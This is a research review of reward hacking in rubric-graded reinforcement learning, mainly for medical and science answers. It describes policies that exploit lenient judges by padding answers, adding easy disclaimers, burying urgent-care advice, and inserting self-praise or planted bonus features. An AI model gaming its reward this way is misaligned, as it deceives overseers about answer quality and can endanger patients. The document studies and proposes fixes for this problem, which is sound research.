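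| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The "wrongly credited" columns give a share of all criteria, including those the answer met. The figures would be higher as a share of unmet criteria alone. All three judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. Undeserved credit is the more dangerous error in training because the policy can learn to produce whatever earns it.

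The next step was to measure how much of what the policy learned was of this kind. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They call the share of these that the whole panel rejects the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

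Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, worth 5, 3, 1 and 1 points. If all three panel judges reject the first and the last, the exploitation rate is 6/10, or 60%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel judge accepts it, which is meant to keep the measure conservative.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
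| Medicine, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight went to criteria that the whole panel thought the answer failed. In science, most of the new credit was already undeserved at the first measurement. The problem was not visible in the weak judge's own scores, which kept rising until training was nearly over. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better with the weak judge. Their share of undeserved credit in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, though the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

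Part of the rise in the exploitation rate may be due to chance rather than to the policy increasingly exploiting its judge. The policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so verdicts vary and some new credits are accidental. When real improvement slows, accidental credits make up a larger share of the new credits, and the exploitation rate goes up. But chance alone would not explain why the weak judge's score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off.

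The size of the exploitation rate is less certain than its trend. Each panel member scored between 79.4 and 81.3 macro-F1 against human experts, on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. On the same test, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. There is therefore no evidence from this test that the panel members are more accurate than the strong judge, and requiring all three to agree didn't help much, at 80.5 and 80.3. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation found under the strong judge may be mistakes by the panel. The panel might also be less accurate on the answers it graded in the study than on this test, because the experts labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which weren't trained to satisfy these judges.

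HealthBench is a partly independent check, because physicians wrote its criteria and a different model, GPT-4.1, applied them. The untrained policy scored 21.4%. Trained with the weak judge, it reached 29.3% at step 200 but fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. Trained with the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The drop with the weak judge is small and comes from a single run.

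Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a larger decline in a later study, *Rubric Dropout*. They trained newer Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On HealthBench Hard, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, Claude's score dropped by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its scores by the same amount throughout, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. The replication isn't fully independent, because several of the researchers also work at Scale AI and the medical rubrics again came from RubricHub.

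### Three ways a judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences by type of error. Three broad types came up about equally often.

As a made-up example, suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks which painkiller is safe for a sore back:

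| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Advises against both ibuprofen and aspirin | Advises against ibuprofen only |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding | "Ask your doctor before combining these medicines" |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Gives a maximum daily dose of paracetamol | "Paracetamol is safest in moderate amounts" |

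A careless judge might credit all three, although the patient would still not know about the aspirin, the bleeding or the dose. The first error is especially striking because the grading instructions allowed credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion. The one exception was for examples introduced by words such as "including", where a single example was enough.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the errors come from rubric grading itself, not from the quirks of one model. That seems plausible, but GPT-5.4 had to describe each failure without mentioning the subject matter, which may have made the judges look more alike than they are.

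In GRPO, undeserved credit can also change which answer training favours. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a judge crediting a generic statement as if it contained the required information. If this happens across many prompts, the policy learns to write "ask your doctor" instead of naming the risk.

### A signal for when to stop

The panel is expensive because three frontier models must grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge and uses the probabilities the policy assigns to words.

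The idea is to compare how the policy writes normally with how it writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. They measure how probable the policy finds each token of those answers when it can see the rubric.
3. They remove the rubric and measure how probable the same policy finds the same tokens.
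4. They take the logarithm of each probability, average the logarithms, and subtract:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because the policy assigns these answers a lower probability when it can't see the rubric that led to them. If a typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is ln(0.45/0.60), or about −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.50, the gap shrinks to about −0.18. The policy is then closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it. A gap that stops shrinking or starts to widen suggests that the policy is no longer learning what the rubric requires, even if its reward is still rising.

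This only works if the answers written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's standard they were. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above about 0.38. So even before training, the model could meet most of the rubrics' criteria when it was shown them.

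Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the best checkpoints by each measure were within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, both measures stopped improving partway through training. Longer answers don't seem to explain this, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stalled.

Stopping at the right time helped only modestly. Across the three sizes of medical policy, the checkpoint with the smallest gap had a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint, while choosing by the training judge's score led to a shortfall of 0.45% to 1.81%. The signal would be more useful in runs like the science ones of Yang and colleagues, where the decline was much steeper, but nobody tested it there.

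The signal also can't show whether the rubric is good, because it only tracks whether the policy is moving towards answers that follow the rubric. The second problem appeared under the strong judge near the end of training, while the gap was still improving.

### The judge agrees, but the answers are worse

In the second half of the study, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy's answers to 500 prompts, taken from the strong-judge run, with the untrained model's answers. The three-model panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without them.

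Errors by the training judge can't explain this result, because the panel itself credited the trained answers with meeting more criteria. The rubric-free ratings suggest what went wrong:

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
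| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and covered more of what the question called for. They got worse in every other respect, though only slightly in safety. Training with a stronger judge still made the decline considerably smaller. When GPT-5.4 rated the answers without a rubric, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31.

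*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same small model and medical prompts but a different training judge. The reversal was even larger. The trained model won 3.1% of rubric-free comparisons against the untrained one, and its answers were nearly four times as long.

One of their examples shows how bad these answers can get. A user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a cough medicine for it. The trained model gives a reasonable answer, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a note on emergencies and signs off again, writes a second full answer with another sign-off, and starts a third before the text breaks off. It recommends the antihistamine cetirizine four times. A rubric that checks only whether the answer mentions antihistamines would not penalize this repetition.

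### How far the reversal depends on the question asked

"Worse" here means worse according to language models. The judges in the Scale AI study were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it also describes the fault the researchers expected to find, so the judges may have penalized long answers more than they would have without the instructions.

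Changing the instructions can change which model wins. Ryu and colleagues used the Scale AI instructions for their main results, then tried a second set on several policies trained with modified rewards. One of these policies won 20.7% of medical comparisons with the untrained model under the first set and 88.6% under the second. Its answers averaged about 6,700 characters, nearly three times the length of the untrained model's, so length evidently counts against an answer much less under the second set. They left the ordinary rubric reward out of the second test because it had done so badly in the first, so it is unclear whether the reversal would survive the change of instructions. This would be easy to check.

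Mahmoud and colleagues found a much weaker reversal on HealthBench conversations, so the choice of prompts matters too. The trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, but its overall rating still fell slightly, by 0.24 points. The rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the prompts where both kinds of grading produced a clear winner. This makes the medical gains of 2025 harder to interpret, since most were measured on HealthBench alone.

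Nor does the reversal happen everywhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared rubric-trained models with the untrained one in four areas, using two rubric-free judges:

| Area | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

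Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in dialogue and writing. They disagreed almost completely in science, which is a good reason not to rely on a single model as judge. Asking doctors and patients which answers they prefer would be better still, but none of these three studies did that for the trained policies.

### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics encouraged long answers. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward avoiding something, such as an error or an invented detail, carried 8.6%.

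| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Any mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Nothing of a forbidden kind | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
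| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are about the easiest thing to add to a medical answer. They make up only 8.4% of the weight but account for roughly a fifth of the total improvement. Specific statements, which require medical knowledge, improved much less.

This imbalance is hard to avoid because no one can list every false, irrelevant or repetitive thing a model might add. HealthBench is somewhat more balanced, partly because it deducts points for mistakes. It puts 76.1% of its weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. The reversal is weaker on HealthBench prompts, which is consistent with this better balance, but two sets of prompts are too few to establish a pattern.

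The researchers also followed individual prompts through training, so that a prompt's difficulty would not be mistaken for poor answer quality. When an answer to a given prompt met more presence criteria, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and contain more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had essentially no relationship to the number of presence criteria met. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. These added mistakes still matter to patients, because one wrong dose can do harm even if the rest of the answer is correct.

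Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. Training made answers longer and raised the presence scores at the same time, so the figures can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. They suggest testing this by changing the weights.

Ryu and colleagues tried this by having a model raise the weights of the absence criteria. The trained policy still won only 8.5% of comparisons, up from 3.1%, and its answers were about as long as before. Adding two general criteria to each rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%.

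These failures are evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the right balance of weights would solve the problem, but missing penalties could still be the cause. Absence had so little weight that doubling it would raise its share only from about 9% to 16%. The two general criteria are also pass-or-fail items in a rubric with around 26 others. Once an answer has failed the one about unnecessary content, more padding doesn't lower its score any further.

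A heavier penalty did work. Ryu and colleagues split each answer into sentences and had the judge decide which were both correct and necessary. They combined the share of such sentences with the ordinary rubric score, so each incorrect or unnecessary sentence lowered the reward a little. The policy trained this way won 68.0% of comparisons with answers less than half as long, and still met nearly as much of the rubric (32.5% by weight, compared with 35.7%). This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reward and the result changed with it. However, the rubric-free instructions also cover correctness and padding, so the new reward trains for much of what the test measures.

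Some evidence from human verdicts supports this. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of rubrics for the search engine Yuanbao, compared a model's choices with people's on 2,000 pairs of search result sets. The choices matched on 79.3% of pairs with the full rubric and 72.8% without its negative criteria, which describe what to avoid. Giving every criterion equal weight made almost no difference, at 79.0%. The negative criteria brought this rubric closer to human judgement, though choosing search results is a different task from answering patients.

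In September, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributed the problem instead to adding up scores across criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy extras. The two explanations overlap, since easy extras are mostly things to include in an answer.

Another weakness in both halves of the Scale AI study is that each setting had only one training run, because a run took 16 high-end graphics processors about a day and a half. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for random variation between training runs. Other teams' repetitions make it unlikely that the main findings are flukes, but the exact percentages could easily shift.

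### Planting a bias to date the start

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has, so it is hard to tell when the policy began to exploit one. Wang and colleagues addressed this in June 2026 with the planted biases described earlier. In their training environment, CHERRL, a clean judge gives each answer a rubric score from 0 to 1, and the answer gets another 0.5 if a biased judge finds the chosen feature. A poor answer with a rubric score of 0.45 therefore gets 0.95 if it contains the feature, which is more than a very good answer that scores 0.90 without it. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions. CHERRL records the rubric score and the bonus separately, so the researchers can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

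Wang and colleagues tested four features on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the policy never used the rewarded feature, which was blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the special layout on HealthBench. They suspect that the policy seldom or never produced these features in those settings, so it had little chance to learn that they increased the reward.

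They dated the start to the step when the average bonus had reached a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the feature appeared in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the highest-scoring answers. They tried all 12 combinations and took the step that came up most often. An average bonus of 0.08 means that 16% of all answers contain the feature, so the "start" marks when the feature has become common, some time after it first appeared.

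The researchers then looked for something in the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, that would predict these dates. They used an odds ratio, which compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

An answer counts as successful if the clean judge gives it more than 0.5. Suppose 10% of successful answers contain self-praise, compared with 20% of unsuccessful ones. The odds of self-praise are then 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, for successful answers and 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, for unsuccessful ones, so the odds ratio is 0.44. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

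| Prompts | Feature that earns the bonus | Start of hacking (step) | Range over the 12 combinations | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A particular layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
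| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Lower odds ratios generally go with later starts. The rank correlation across the six runs is about −0.83, and chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 6% of the time. Most of the pattern comes from self-praise, which had by far the lowest odds ratios and the latest starts on both sets of prompts. The other four runs differ too little to mean much. When Wang and colleagues repeated the HealthBench run for certain words with other bonus sizes, the odds ratio for the same feature varied between 0.79 and 0.91.

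Larger bonuses also made hacking start earlier. In those repeated runs, it started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. It then spread quickly. With the 0.5 bonus, the share of answers containing the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The layout spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the size of the bonus, probably because it was hard for the small policy to produce.

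The odds ratio leaves out how often the policy produces the feature. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied that frequency by the judge's false-positive rate for the feature. In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. Their judges checked mathematics answers against a reference, so the rule may need changes for rubrics, but it would also explain why rare features went unexploited in CHERRL.

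The self-praising policy began hacking hundreds of steps after the other two, but it did the most damage. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The two policies that hacked early ended slightly above 42.8, while the self-praising policy fell to 36.1. Self-praise also did the most harm on VerInstruct. This makes some sense, because a low odds ratio means that the feature tends to appear in bad answers, so the policy has to give up more quality to get the bonus. If the pattern holds for other biases, the ones that take longest to appear may do the most harm.

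CHERRL can date hacking only when it exploits a bias that the designers planted. Its clean judge is still a language model applying a rubric, and could make any of the errors that the Scale AI panel found. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is fairly close, but the average doesn't show whether the judge errs in a direction that a policy could exploit. The planted biases are also simpler than natural ones, which may be weaker and act together. All the runs used one small policy. The dates are still useful for testing detection methods, because they provide known answers to check against. Wang and colleagues used them to test an agent that searches training logs for reward hacking.

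## September 2026: changing how criteria are combined

In the CHERRL runs, a planted bonus let a poor answer outscore a very good one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that ordinary criteria can have the same effect when the reward is a weighted sum. Points for easy extras can offset a missed decision, just as points for correct calculation steps offset the missing bicarbonate dose.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, using an ordinary weighted sum of the rubric criteria as the reward and three random seeds. They then graded its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set is specific to each conversation and closely resembles the training rubrics. The other, the physician-consensus set, tests whether the reply gets the main decision right for that user. The score on the conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on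 the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early in training. When the researchers repeated the runs, the consensus score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave these scores. It agrees with physicians on the consensus criteria almost as well as physicians agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on an F1 measure), though it does worse on complex responses. Other judges also saw a fall, but not of the same size:

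| Judge of the consensus criteria | Untrained | Trained on the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the training judge, Doubao-mini. A developer who tested the policy with Doubao-lite would have thought the problem fairly minor.

The trained policy's long answer to "My baby has a fever" failed two consensus criteria. One requires that a referral to emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The other requires the answer either to ask for the facts that determine whether the case is an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation. In another case, the advice to call 911 did not appear until 2,165 characters into the reply.

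### Editing answers to see what earns points

The researchers also tested the reward before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that mirror what trained policies do, and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
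| Mention only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The last two columns are for the repairs described below. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by less than one, so a policy that did both would gain roughly six points.

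The repairs mostly removed the reward for naming things, and ProRubric penalized the needless test. But deleting the key recommendation still lowered scores by at most 2.2 points. Perhaps many of the untrained answers already failed the group of criteria that contained it, so deleting it could not lower their score for that group.

### Grouping criteria by phase of care

The proposed repair, ProRubric, stops paying for criteria one at a time:

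1. Before training, a model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of care. In an urgent case, these might be ruling out danger, finding the cause and deciding where the patient should go.
2. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph that describes what a good answer achieves.
3. It ends the paragraph with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
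4. A program gives each group the combined weight of its criteria, ignoring minus signs.
5. During training, the judge returns one yes-or-no verdict per group.

Written as a formula:

reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

Here W is the weight of a group. The score g is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group and the failure clause doesn't apply, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a group has two criteria of equal weight. The policy tells a parent to seek urgent care in 20% of its answers and reminds them to give fluids in 50%. If the two are independent, the expected reward changes as follows:

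| Policy | Urgent care | Fluids | Weighted sum | One group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Mentions fluids more often | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Advises urgent care more often | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The weighted sum increases by 0.20 for either improvement, so the policy can gain just as much reward by learning the easier one. With grouping, better advice on urgent care still adds 0.20, but more reminders about fluids add only 0.08. In general, the gain from improving one criterion is proportional to the probability that the answer meets the other criteria in its group.

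Putting too many criteria into one group leaves little training signal for GRPO. When the researchers put all of a prompt's criteria into one group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets.

Groups can still make up for one another, because the reward adds them together. One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria into four groups:

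| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Examination and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that fails the emergency group and passes the others still scores 174/233, or 0.75. Failing the group on possible causes would lower the score by twice as much, even though this person first needs to know to get urgent care. Each group's weight is the sum of the old weights of its criteria, so any flaws in those weights carry over.

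### Better than the weighted sum, worse than no training

ProRubric scored 35.0 on the ordinary criteria and 36.8 on the consensus criteria. It beat the weighted sum on both, but its consensus score was still 17 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Model judges without a rubric gave conflicting results on whether training had helped. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric policy's answer over the untrained model's in 67% of medical pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answer in 80%.

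A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model helps ProRubric more than it helps the weighted sum. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 30.5 on the ordinary criteria and 48.0 on the consensus criteria, while the weighted sum scored 27.7 and 27.9. ProRubric keeps about half of its gain in coverage and avoids most of the loss, which seems a better tradeoff for medical advice.

Plain imitation did even better in medicine. The researchers trained the same model to copy RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The model scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria and about the same as ProRubric on the ordinary ones. But it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing. So high rubric scores and appropriate answers can go together, and the problem arises when a policy searches for its own way to a high score.

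### How much of the loss comes from the sum

The paper's causal claim rests on runs that changed one thing at a time:

| Training reward (Qwen3-4B) | Consensus criteria | Ordinary criteria | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
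| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

The weighted sum lost 28.1 points on the consensus criteria. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of those points, or about a third. Implicit aggregation, which uses one overall score, recovered 10.7, or nearly 40%. This is good evidence that how criteria are combined matters, but it leaves about 60% of the loss unexplained.

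It also suggests that all-or-nothing scoring isn't essential. Implicit aggregation, a method from 2025, did as well as ProRubric in medicine. A version of ProRubric that gives partial credit for each group also did as well, scoring 36.3. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is no more than the variation between seeds.

Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed incomplete rubrics instead, and the last two rows of the table support their explanation. The added criterion covers whether the answer responds to the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it recovered 8.2 points under the weighted sum, almost as much as regrouping the whole rubric. Combined with ProRubric, it recovered 17.1 points, close to the 19.0 expected if the two repairs worked independently. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right.

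The added criterion covers nearly the same things as the consensus criteria, so the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric. It still worked far better here than the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added. A likely reason is that it received between a sixth and a third of the total weight, while theirs shared the total with about 26 others.

The reweighting run fits poorly with the idea that extras make up for a missed decision. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting or duplicates. If all criteria had started with similar weights, the critical ones would have gone from 13.5% to nearly 40% of the total. Missing the decision should then have lowered the reward much more, yet the consensus score didn't improve.

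A better explanation for that run may be that the policy often stated the decision but buried it. The share of desirable consensus criteria that Doubao-lite credited but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected was 27.5% for the untrained model's answers and about 45% for the trained policy's. If the training judge was similarly lenient, it would have credited advice to call 911 wherever it appeared in an answer. Raising the weight of that advice wouldn't help, because the rubric has no criterion against burying it.

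Grouping may also change how the judge evaluates a response. In these runs, the judge saw a group's criteria together and returned one verdict for the group. When judging whether a whole phase of care succeeded, it may detect padding that no criterion mentions. The paper doesn't include a run that separates this effect from the effect of combining scores differently. Such a run could have the judge grade each criterion separately and a program combine the verdicts by group.

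Length is also harder to rule out as an explanation than the researchers suggest. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and recovered only 1.1 points, but the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

### Why medicine suffered and writing improved

The researchers repeated the comparison in four areas, with 200 test prompts in each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked whether answers dealt with the main request first, suited the user, avoided unnecessary material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns come from the edit test with the weighted sum:

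| Area | Change after training on the weighted sum | Change after training with ProRubric | Points for naming an item | Points for adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine had the highest rewards for both kinds of addition and the largest fall. Science criteria often require something substantial, such as deriving a threshold energy, so naming an item earned no reward. The science policy could still gain reward by adding correct but unrequested material.

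The edit test does not explain the writing results. Unrequested material raised scores more in writing than in science or dialogue, yet the writing answers improved, and both rubric-free judges almost always preferred the trained model's answers. The researchers leave the reason open. The untrained model scored lowest in writing, so it had the most room to improve there, and extra detail in a story or essay may be part of what the user wanted. Model judges can also favour machine-written prose that readers dislike, and no human readers compared these answers.

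The science results show that a judge can detect padding and still prefer the padded answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, but it judged that at most 1% of the trained answers it preferred were free of unnecessary material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained ones. It apparently gave more weight to completeness than to brevity, while GPT-5.6-luna did the opposite.

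ProRubric does worse than the weighted sum when the user wants breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests answers to scholarly questions, it scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9. Science rubrics also average 7.5 criteria per question, while those in the other three areas have 27 to 32, so these results can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

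In June, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, had proposed a softer rule. An answer shouldn't earn much for using evidence well if the evidence is false. A model therefore marks which criteria depend on others, and a program reduces the credit when a prerequisite probably fails. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the formula is:

credit = judge's score × (p + (1 − p) × r)

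Here p is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds, and r is the share of credit that remains if it fails. Lv and colleagues set r to 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances. Suppose the judge scores an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence, but the estimated probability that its facts are right is 0.1. If the dependency is strong, the credit for evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

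On 500 HealthBench conversations, a Qwen2.5-7B policy scored 56.7 with the weighted sum and 62.9 with this rule. When a failed prerequisite removed all credit, the score was 54.6. Lv and colleagues suggest that a strict rule discards deserved credit when the judge makes a mistake. All-or-nothing groups could have the same problem, though ProRubric avoids part of it by using one verdict per group.

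They also tried writing the dependencies into the criteria while keeping the weighted sum. This raised the average score across three benchmarks and two policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the new rule. Clearer criteria thus achieved about half the new rule's gain, which again suggests that both the criteria and how they are combined matter.

People compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each answer. Leaving out ties, they preferred the softer rule to the weighted sum 72.9% of the time. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical facts were right.

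### Training on one group at a time

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, train on one group of criteria at a time instead of adding the groups' scores together. They sort HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and train the policy on each group for a full pass through the data. During the accuracy pass, a response can't make up for inaccuracy by being complete.

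Qwen3-4B scored 0.716 out of 1 with this method and 0.690 with the weighted sum, averaged over five seeds. Gains at three other model sizes ranged from 0.011 to 0.026. The order of the groups also affected the score. Trying every group on 30% of the data before each pass, then training on the best one, raised the score to 0.746. Training steps took less than half as long because the judge's rubrics were shorter.

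Lan and colleagues explain the gain by noting that a sum varies less between answers than its parts do. They measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. This explanation is weak for GRPO because GRPO scales small differences back up. A smaller spread does harm only if the judge's errors don't shrink with it, and averaging usually shrinks them too.

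Qwen3-32B was the judge in both training and the main test, and it used the same kind of criteria in both. The study had no separate check like the consensus criteria, so its gains could hide the problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

Some judges return a continuous score based on how much more likely they are to answer "yes" than "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that equally weighted criteria can then have very different influence. They define a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't.

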